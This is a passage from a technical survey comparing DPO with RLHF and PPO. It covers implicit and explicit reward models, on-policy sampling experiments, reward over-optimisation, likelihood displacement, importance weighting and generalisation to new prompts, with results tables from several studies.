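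The theorem shows that a policy can rank well without generating well, but not how many labels are needed to find such a policy. In the experiment, 1,000 labels were enough for one task. Together, these results make it unlikely that difficulty in generating is what generally lowers the accuracy of implicit rewards.

Swamy and colleagues could still be right that rewards are simpler than policies, because their hypothesis concerns the final trained policy. Razin and colleagues accept that a gap between judging and generating may explain why RLHF policies do better than DPO policies. Their Hamiltonian model has such a gap, since it can recognise a valid route but can't produce one. Reinforcement learning could use an accurate judge to improve the policy, as long as the policy sometimes samples a valid route.

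But some of the evidence for the simplicity hypothesis also fits its rival. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the implicit reward predicted held-out labels less well than an explicit reward did, which could equally be because it depends on particular tokens. Their experiment with two-word summaries is harder to explain this way. New two-word summaries often share no words with the labelled ones, so if token dependence were the whole explanation, an explicit reward should have helped a great deal, but it made little difference.

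### Using prompts without labels

A reward model that generalises well can also score responses to prompts that no annotator has seen. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) studies how much this helps by comparing DPO with two versions of training on an explicit reward. The first adds responses that the policy generates, and the second also adds new, unlabelled prompts. DPO performed poorly in synthetic problems with a single decision per prompt. Li, Xu and Yu conclude that training the policy on this extra data is key to benefiting from the reward model's generalisation.

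Suppose, as an extreme case, that annotators have labelled responses to 100 prompts and the developer has another 10,000 prompts without labels. The reward depends on two features that all prompts share, but the policy has separate parameters for each prompt, so DPO leaves the policy unchanged on the unlabelled prompts. A reward model can learn the two features from the labels, and reinforcement learning can then use its scores to improve the policy on every prompt.

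Real policies share parameters between prompts, so they have less need for unlabelled prompts. In the earlier log-linear case, where the policy and the reward use the same features, fitting the labels determines the policy for every prompt, so unlabelled prompts add nothing. Unlabelled prompts also can't correct a mistake in the reward, and training on them would spread it to more prompts.

Implicit rewards can make use of unlabelled prompts too. Lin and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model with DPO, then sampled eight responses to each of a set of new prompts. They scored the responses with either the implicit reward or an explicit reward model trained on the same labels, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. DPO alone had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. After two rounds of this process, the win rate was 11.1% with the implicit reward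 and 13.9% with the explicit one. Neither version received new labels, so the explicit reward made better use of the same information in this experiment. However, the experiment used a single small model, and the researchers give no margin of error for the win rates.

### Does better ranking give a better policy?

A policy can produce good responses even if its implicit reward ranks many others badly. In the example with four replies, the update made the policy more likely to say "yes". If "yes" is a good answer, it doesn't matter much whether the implicit reward ranks "sure" and "never" correctly, because the policy will seldom give either reply. Poor ranking matters more when a developer uses the implicit reward to label new responses, as in the experiment above.

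Accuracy also doesn't fully measure how useful a reward is for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Razin and different colleagues, analyses how long policy-gradient training takes to raise the true reward by a given amount. They prove that progress is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to most of the initial policy's responses, because the training objective is then almost flat. Progress therefore depends on the variance of the scores under that policy, which accuracy doesn't determine.

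Suppose responses are bad, adequate or excellent. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0, 0.02 and 1. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, which wrongly ranks adequate responses above excellent ones. If the initial policy gives bad responses 50% of the time, adequate ones 49.9% and excellent ones 0.1%, the variance of the reward is about 0.001 under the first model and 0.25 under the second. The less accurate model will therefore move the policy away from bad responses much faster. For a policy that already divides its responses equally between adequate and excellent, the first model works better. Its variance is 0.24, compared with 0.0025 for the second, which would also push the policy towards adequate responses. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy being trained, and a benchmark that measures only accuracy can't account for this.

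On this measure, too, the evidence mostly favours explicit rewards. In Razin and colleagues' chat experiment, the average difference between the two scores in a pair was 1.01 standard deviations for the explicit model and 0.81 for the implicit reward. The explicit model's differences were larger even on code, where its ranking was less accurate. But these differences were measured on stored test responses, whereas the theory concerns responses from the policy about to be trained.

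More recent work supports the link between better ranking and a better policy. In the experiments behind DP3O, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of preference model from the same checkpoint, with the same labels, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. They generated between 2 and 16 responses to each test prompt and used each model to pick the best and worst. The explicit model was more accurate at every number of responses. It also matched the true preference probabilities more closely, but this comparison may be unfair because their printed formula for the implicit probabilities omits $\beta$. If $\beta$ is well below 1, the omission would make those probabilities too extreme, though it wouldn't change how the model ranks responses.

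Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the model classes. The reward layer has one weight for each dimension of the hidden representation, while the output layer has that many for every token in the vocabulary. With 2,560 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, the reward layer has 2,560 weights and the output layer has 128 million. But in both models, training also updates the rest of the network, which has billions of parameters, so we can't tell how many labels each model needs by counting the weights in its last layer.

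They also replaced the explicit model that supplies DP3O's soft labels with an implicit one, keeping the stored responses the same. The resulting policy had a lower win rate and a smaller gain in true reward. Neither version trained on new responses, so the difference can't come from on-policy sampling.

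## Experiments that separate data, loss and reward model

Zhang and colleagues changed only the preference model behind DP3O's labels, so they could attribute the better policy to it. Most comparisons of RLHF with DPO change the reward, the responses and the loss all at once. Five studies come closer to separating them. Four date from 2024 and one from 2025, and none trained a policy with more than 34 billion parameters, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in current models. (Song, Kim and Swamy and their colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, ran experiments mainly to test their own theories.)

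### The same loss on different responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. (This is a different group from Tang, Chen and He, who derived the bound with the reward shift error.) They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human labels, then used it in place of annotators to relabel the stored pairs and judge the final policies.

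Offline training applied the loss directly to the relabelled pairs. For online training, the researchers first fitted a preference model to the same pairs. At each step, they sampled two responses from the current policy, and the preference model picked the winner. The policy and the preference model each had 770 million parameters. As in standard RLHF, the online policy therefore received no fresh labels.

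Researchers compared online and offline training on four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally had a higher win rate. Without matching KL divergence, one method could look better just because its policy had moved further from the starting policy. Online training's best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summaries and helpfulness. The offline method had more tuning, since the researchers pooled its results over several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths. But online training used more compute. All the prompts also came from the training set, so the experiment doesn't show how either policy handles new ones.

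Online training still differed from offline training in its responses and labels. To separate the effects of these differences from the effect of training order, the researchers saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, this reproduced the online run almost exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than one trained on the original offline data, except on general chat, where it came close to the online result. The shuffled data had the same responses and labels as the online run, so neither coverage nor a better judge can by itself explain the gap between the shuffled and online results. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses can come from a slightly older version of the policy.

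The order of the training data mattered less with a different loss or a larger policy. With supervised training on the preferred response in each pair instead of IPO, shuffled data did about as well as online training. With IPO, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank on two of three tasks as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank more slowly.

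This is what we might expect if a small policy can't fit all the pairs. With shuffled data, it has to compromise across everything the online run sampled, including responses it is no longer likely to give, whereas online training concentrates on its current responses. A larger policy needs to compromise less. However, the larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so their size may not be the only reason.

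High-quality responses alone didn't make offline training effective. The researchers sampled pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly. It worked better on pairs in which at least one response came from the starting policy.

A possible reason is that the loss constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Suppose the starting policy gives each of two excellent summaries a probability of one in a million. With $\beta=0.1$ and labels that always prefer the same summary, the IPO loss is lowest when that summary is about 150 times as likely as the other. The policy can reach that ratio while almost never writing either summary.

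Tang and colleagues regard this result as a failure of existing theory because they think the theory predicts a policy better than the one that generated the data. But IPO's theoretical optimum reweights the reference policy, not the data-generating policy. If the KL penalty is strong enough, this optimum can be worse than the data-generating policy, even with perfect coverage.

### Offline policies rank better but write worse

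Offline training made the policy's implicit reward a better classifier of the stored pairs, raising its accuracy from chance to between 60% and 70%. The online policies stayed at around 50% or slightly below, yet they produced better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Each accuracy estimate came from a single run and 256 pairs, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points, much smaller than the difference between online and offline policies.

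Tang and colleagues attribute this to the changing data in online training. As the policy learns to rank one batch, its responses also change, so it never trains for long on a fixed set of pairs. Offline training reuses the same pairs, and the policy can learn to rank them by lowering the probability of both responses, but lowering that of the rejected one more. The probability of the preferred responses in the stored data fell in every type of run, and fell most in the offline runs.

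This is evidence against trying to improve DPO just by making its implicit reward more accurate on stored pairs, but not against using an accurate explicit reward. On the pairs from the online run, the separate preference model was more accurate than either kind of policy, although its accuracy fell as the policy drifted from the original data. That model took both responses as input together, whereas an ordinary reward model scores one at a time, so its higher accuracy may not come only from being separate from the policy.

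None of the policies, including the online ones, could rank its own responses significantly better than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an exactly optimal policy would rank them all correctly. The researchers conclude that their policies were probably far from optimal, so theorems that assume exact optimisation may not describe these runs well.

### When the best responses are rare

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) tested when on-policy sampling is most useful, using three tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length. In the first, shorter was always better, so the best responses were rare under the reference policy. In the second, the best length was the average length in the dataset, so good responses were already common. The third also rewarded short responses, but most of its preference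 data came from a distribution of much shorter responses than the reference policy usually produced.

One experiment varied the age of the samples by changing how many responses PPO collected at a time. Each update used 64 responses, so when PPO collected 64, every update used new samples. When it collected 256, it made four updates before sampling again, and the last used responses from a policy three updates old.

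Fresher samples sped up learning when short responses were best, and the difference was greatest in the third task. When the average length was best, the age of the samples made almost no difference. Fresher samples also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with two other training algorithms.

Because the reward model and loss stayed the same, these experiments isolate the effect of sample age better than a comparison of PPO with DPO would. They support the coverage view, since fresh samples helped most when the policy had to move towards responses it rarely gave. But the researchers compared most runs after equal numbers of updates, not at equal KL divergence. A run with fresher samples may have been ahead because it had moved further from its starting point, so the results are stronger evidence of faster learning than of a better final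 policy.

The choice of loss can matter even without new responses. Tajwar and colleagues also compared DPO with supervised training on only the preferred responses, using the same stored pairs. DPO did better on the two tasks where short responses were best, and the two methods performed similarly when the average length was best. DPO also did better on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model.

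DPO with new samples converged faster and to a better policy than either offline DPO or PPO on the two short-response tasks. The policy generated several responses, and a learned reward model chose the best and worst for DPO to train on. This suggests that offline DPO's disadvantage doesn't come from its loss. All the methods again performed similarly when good responses were already common.

The experiments also show that DPO doesn't always make the preferred responses less likely. On AlpacaFarm, with the small Pythia model, both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. On UltraFeedback, with the larger Mistral model, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to the larger model's capacity and partly to UltraFeedback's data, where the two responses in a pair differed more because they often came from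 language models of different ability.

### DPO and PPO with the same labels

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, separately with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO used the same labels as PPO's reward model. They used 60,908 pairs from each dataset except Chatbot Arena, which had 20,465. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, on which the model averaged 56.8 before preference training.

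| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, but that gain came from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was 0.2 points lower on average.

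The two methods differ in loss, reward and responses, so we can't tell from these scores what gave PPO its small lead. PPO also used more compute, and the researchers didn't match the policies' KL divergences.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score varied by 6.3 points across the five datasets, from 54.7 to 61.0. Even changing how UltraFeedback's ratings were converted into preference labels had as much effect as switching algorithms. DPO averaged 60.3 with labels based on a single overall rating, and 61.0 with labels based on the average of separate ratings for different qualities.

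Ivison and colleagues then kept PPO's training prompts the same and compared reward models of two sizes, trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets. The best-of-16 score measures the quality of the response that the reward model picks from 16 samples, and GSM8k tests grade-school mathematics.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8k after PPO | Average after PPO |
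|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench produced the policy with the lowest average score. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' argument that accuracy alone doesn't measure how useful a reward model is for training. The larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved the policy by only 0.6 points on average, mostly because of a five-point gain on GSM8k. It learned from the same preference labels as the smaller one, but had more knowledge from pretraining. The mixture models learned from additional labels, so comparing their policies with DPO trained on UltraFeedback would be unfair to DPO.

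The researchers repeated the algorithm comparison with Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an eight-billion-parameter reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter one 65.8. (The paper's text has DPO ahead of PPO in this experiment, but its reported scores show the opposite.)

### Larger gaps on safety and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found larger differences. They trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, whose labels cover safety and helpfulness. They started either from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, or from the same model after further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses. Separate evaluation models measured each policy's safety and its helpfulness relative to the dataset's official model.

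| Starting model | Method | Safe responses | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Alpaca | PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Alpaca, then safe responses | DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Alpaca, then safe responses | PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Alpaca, then safe responses | Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The extra fine-tuning brought the starting policy closer to the stored responses and raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Removing the pairs in which both responses had the same safety label raised the rate to 95.8% but reduced helpfulness to −2.86. Iterative DPO, which generated new responses and labelled them with a learned reward model, matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful.

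These results support the view that DPO performs worse when its stored responses differ from those the policy generates. They don't explain why iterative DPO remained less helpful than PPO. Iterative DPO reset its reference policy to the latest policy each round, so the two methods may also have had different KL divergences from the starting model.

The gap between DPO and PPO was smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data. A reward model that neither DPO nor PPO had trained on gave average scores of 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO, so iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap. In direct comparisons of PPO and DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO 42% of the time and DPO 30%, and the rest were ties.

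PPO's results on code depended heavily on how it was implemented. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, with test results as the reward. The fine-tuned model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in five attempts, and a basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling PPO's estimates of how good each response was raised the result to 38.1%. Larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy gradually follow the trained policy raised it to 44.4%. Iterative DPO reached 34.2%, so it would have looked better than PPO if they had tested only the basic version.

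On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, DPO trained on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs solved none of the test problems. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%, the original fine-tuned model 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. Tests determined whether each program was correct, so these results can't show whether learning a separate reward model helps. They also don't prove that DPO is unsuitable for problems with a reliable verifier, as later experiments on mathematics show.

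### How often to refresh the samples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often DPO updates the copy of the policy that generates its training responses. Offline DPO always sampled from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Semi-online DPO refreshed the copy after a fixed number of training updates, and online DPO sampled from the current policy at every update. They also trained the same model with GRPO, sampling from the current policy at every update.

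A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, scored the responses to general instructions. All the methods used these same sources of reward, so a better reward source can't explain the differences in their results. The starting policy generated the offline responses, which is usually more favourable to DPO than using a dataset written by other models.

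The researchers trained separate models for the two tasks. In the table, Math500 is the percentage of problems solved, AlpacaEval 2 is the length-controlled win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and Arena-Hard is the score with GPT-4o as judge.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
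| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling did no harm. On general instructions, semi-online DPO with ten updates between refreshes nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 7.4 points lower on Arena-Hard. Training was unstable with 100 updates between refreshes. The instruction task had only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered all of them once.

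Checking new answers in mathematics gives the policy new information about which ones are correct, but scoring new responses to general instructions with a fixed reward model adds no information about human preferences. Refreshing the samples still helped with general instructions, as it did in Tang and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that on-policy sampling has benefits beyond collecting new labels.

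But part of the advantage over offline DPO could come from a weaker limit on how far the model moved from its starting point, because in some runs Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy along with the sampler. They did this because online DPO on mathematics tended to collapse into very short answers when the reference stayed fixed. The online methods also used extra compute to generate new responses.

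The instruction scores also need some caution, because Athene-RM-8B tended to favour longer answers and the online policies' responses grew longer during training. Selecting checkpoints with a length-adjusted reward reduced this problem. Online DPO on general instructions raised win rates but lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both tasks together gave scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

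GRPO and online DPO performed similarly on mathematics, and each did better on one of the two instruction benchmarks in the table. None of three further changes made a substantial difference on mathematics: combining the two losses, adding supervised training on the correct answers, and comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one. In these experiments, the choice of loss mattered much less than whether the policy trained on recent samples.

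Lanchantin and colleagues' result suggests that DPO can compete with reinforcement learning when rewards are reliable, contrary to the impression from Xu and colleagues' code experiments. The two studies used different models, tasks and settings, so we can't attribute DPO's better result to frequent refreshes alone. Lanchantin and colleagues also had to tune DPO carefully, because its training often diverged suddenly until they changed an optimiser setting. Similarly, PPO had performed badly on code until Xu and colleagues improved its implementation.

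### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Variable changed | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | New samples instead of stored pairs, with the same loss | Higher best win rate on all four datasets | A separate preference model labelled the new samples; more compute |
| Tang and colleagues | Order of the same labelled pairs | Shuffling removed most of the online advantage, except on chat | Limited capacity of a small policy |
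| Tajwar and colleagues | Age of PPO's samples | Fresher samples sped up learning when good responses were rare | Unequal KL divergence |
| Tajwar and colleagues | DPO instead of supervised training on the same pairs | DPO did better when good responses were rare | Unequal KL divergence |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO instead of DPO, with the same labels | Average score 0.7 points higher | Loss, responses and type of reward all changed; more compute |
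| Ivison and colleagues | Preference dataset, with DPO | Average scores from 54.7 to 61.0 | Prompts, responses and annotators all changed; one dataset was smaller |
| Ivison and colleagues | Reward model with 70 instead of 13 billion parameters | Average score 0.6 points higher | More knowledge from pretraining; more compute |
| Xu and colleagues | PPO instead of DPO on dialogue | GPT-4 preferred PPO 42% of the time and DPO 30% | A model as judge; unequal KL divergence |
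| Lanchantin and colleagues | Online instead of offline samples for DPO | Math500 score of 58.7 instead of 53.7 | Reference policy updated in some runs; more compute |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | GRPO instead of online DPO | Math500 score of 58.1 instead of 58.7 | Different numbers of responses per update; separate tuning |

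## Over-optimisation, new prompts and disagreeing annotators

A policy that improves during training can still perform poorly if training goes on too long, if users send prompts unlike the training ones, or if the annotators' preferences differed. Each problem can affect both RLHF and DPO, and each breaks some of the assumptions behind the error bounds.

### Training for too long

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in RLHF by using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. As the proxy score increased, the gold score rose and then fell.

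Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial gold score to zero. The gold scores followed the curves

$$\text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(a-c\log d),\qquad\qquad \text{best-of-}K\text{ sampling: } d\,(a-c\,d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $c$ depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-$K$ curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at $e$ times the distance of its peak. If the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 10, the formula predicts that a policy at 74 will be no better than the initial one.

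Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. If the gold score and the noise were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the proxy score were their sum, the gold score would rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. It would never fall. We would expect a fall if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the labelled responses.

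DPO shows the same pattern, although it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method with a hinge loss. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, policies did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The one-billion-parameter model began degrading almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly degraded.

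Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The match is therefore weak evidence that the two methods degrade for the same reason.

In both routes, a developer can't tell from the quantity that training optimises when the policy's quality has peaked. In RLHF, the proxy score keeps rising past the peak. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little relationship between a policy's win rate and either its DPO loss or the accuracy of its implicit reward. The developer needs new judgements of the policy's responses to know when to stop training.

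### When preferred responses lose probability

DPO can degrade because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of stored responses. Suppose the stored responses account for nearly all of the reference policy's probability, and training cuts each of them to 5% of its original probability and moves the freed probability to one unjudged response whose reference probability is one in a million. Every difference between log-ratios is still zero, so the DPO loss is still $\ln 2$, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is now about 13.

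The loss can even fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. In the earlier example of two summaries, suppose the log-probability of A drops from −40 to −43 and that of B from −42 to −52. A's implicit reward is then 0.7 higher than B's and the loss is 0.40, although A is 20 times less likely than before. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement and showed that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

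Song and colleagues gave one reason why a fall in the probability of preferred responses may be harmless. Another is that developers often fine-tune the reference policy on those responses before DPO. The preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference, and their average log-ratio is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

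which has to become negative when the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose as preferred responses lost probability, and fell only after a certain point. What matters is where the probability goes, and the stored pairs don't contain that information. In RLHF, the policy samples the responses that gain probability and the reward model scores them, so it can correct a harmful shift if the reward model recognises it.

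### Reweighting the data that already exist

Two papers from 2025 use importance weighting to try to prevent this drift without new responses or labels. Stored pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce get more weight, and the others get less.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) apply it to DPO in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They first expand the DPO loss around the reference policy. The expansion contains the term $\tfrac{\beta^2}{8}\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$, where $\rho$ is the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. When the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of this term is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty, so the term restrains the policy as the penalty would. With stored pairs, the two gradients agree only near the reference policy. In the example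 above, $\rho$ is zero on every pair, so the term has no effect.

The remedy multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the stored responses came from the reference policy, the weighted average over stored pairs equals the average over pairs from the current policy. The weights can be very large for long responses, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them. Their formula takes a maximum, which would set a floor, but they describe a cap in the text. The best cap in their tests was about 2.7.

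They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, using three random seeds and a gold reward model as the judge. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while weighted DPO kept improving or levelled off. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 chose weighted DPO's answers over the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 6.3% for weighted DPO, 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for χPO, the method with the chi-squared penalty.

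Weighting seems to work mainly by ending training early. The average probability ratio fell during training, so the stored pairs had less and less influence. In the example where every stored response has lost 95% of its probability, each pair has a weight of 0.0025, so learning has almost stopped. But nothing pulls the policy back or shows whether the unjudged response is any good.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the same weights to retrain the reward model in RLHF. It assumes that the reward class doesn't contain the true reward, so the best fit depends on which policy's responses annotators compared. In the earlier example of short, medium and long answers, a weak reward model scored all three equally. If the policy drifts towards long answers, weighting increases the influence of comparisons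 between medium and long ones, and the refitted reward model can score long answers higher. If the class does contain the true reward, a reward model fitted to unlimited labels needs no correction.

The table shows how often a gold reward model scored each policy's responses higher than the dataset's. The last column is for a reward model retrained twice with weights.

| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | With retrained reward model |
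|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The retrained version does best in every row, but DPO and standard reinforcement learning each beat the other in three. Only the first row is an average over several seeds. Ackermann and colleagues also found that DPO did better than the online methods when labels were scarce and worse when they were plentiful, the reverse of what Nika and colleagues' bounds suggest.

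It's unclear how much of the gain comes from importance weighting. The method raises the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so a pair that the current policy is $e^{200}$ times less likely to produce than the initial policy still counts 82% as much as a pair whose probability hasn't changed. The method also replaces the KL reference with the latest policy each time it retrains the reward model. In a single-seed test with the smallest model, the new reference alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with the new reference 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two.

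The error bounds that account for coverage still hold during over-optimisation. The reward shift bound becomes looser as the policy leaves the labelled responses, and the pessimistic methods of Zhu, Zhan, Huang and their colleagues penalise the policy for leaving them. The guarantees for these methods require realisability, which Ackermann and colleagues assume fails. Ackermann and colleagues' bound doesn't require it, but grows in proportion to the largest weight and covers only the reward model's loss. Li and colleagues' result that longer training helps doesn't apply, because it assumes the true reward. Im and Li's guarantees cover only the ranking of pairs, so they can remain true while the policy gets worse.

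### New kinds of prompt

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023), an early study of new prompts, found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, especially to prompts far from the training distribution. RLHF also made the responses less varied. The study didn't test DPO.

Much of the newer evidence that on-policy training generalises further also compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, summarises several of these studies. In one, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate using absolute directions such as north and east, then tested it with relative ones such as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

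Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets less when it learns a new task by reinforcement learning than by supervised fine-tuning, at the same performance on that task. The model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning's advantage came entirely from training on the model's own samples. Adding negative examples to the positive ones made no noticeable difference.

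If that result held for preference labels, offline DPO would cause roughly as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, because both train on stored responses, and online DPO would cause roughly as little as reinforcement learning. But DPO's loss includes a reference policy, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks, so the result may not carry over.

The preference experiments described earlier suggest a smaller difference. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, PPO had only a small lead over DPO, although most of the benchmarks were unlike the preference data. Explicit reward models had only a modest advantage over implicit rewards on the unfamiliar datasets that Lin and colleagues tested. On-policy sampling doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, since Lanchantin and colleagues' model got worse at mathematics after online DPO on general instructions.

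Results from reasoning models and agents are also becoming a poorer guide to RLHF. Lambert reports that recent training recipes for agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty against a reference policy. His group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe for agents that use a computer terminal but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe. He notes that rewards checked by a program are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned ones. Song and colleagues' argument for RLHF's advantage over DPO depends on the penalty, so success without one doesn't test that argument.

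The bounds based on the number of training prompts assume that new prompts come from the training distribution, but they still give a weaker guarantee if only some prompts are unlike the training ones. Suppose a bound guarantees an average reward of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 30% of users' prompts are unlike the training ones. The guaranteed average is then $0.7\times0.8=0.56$, and it falls to 0 if all the prompts are unlike the training ones.

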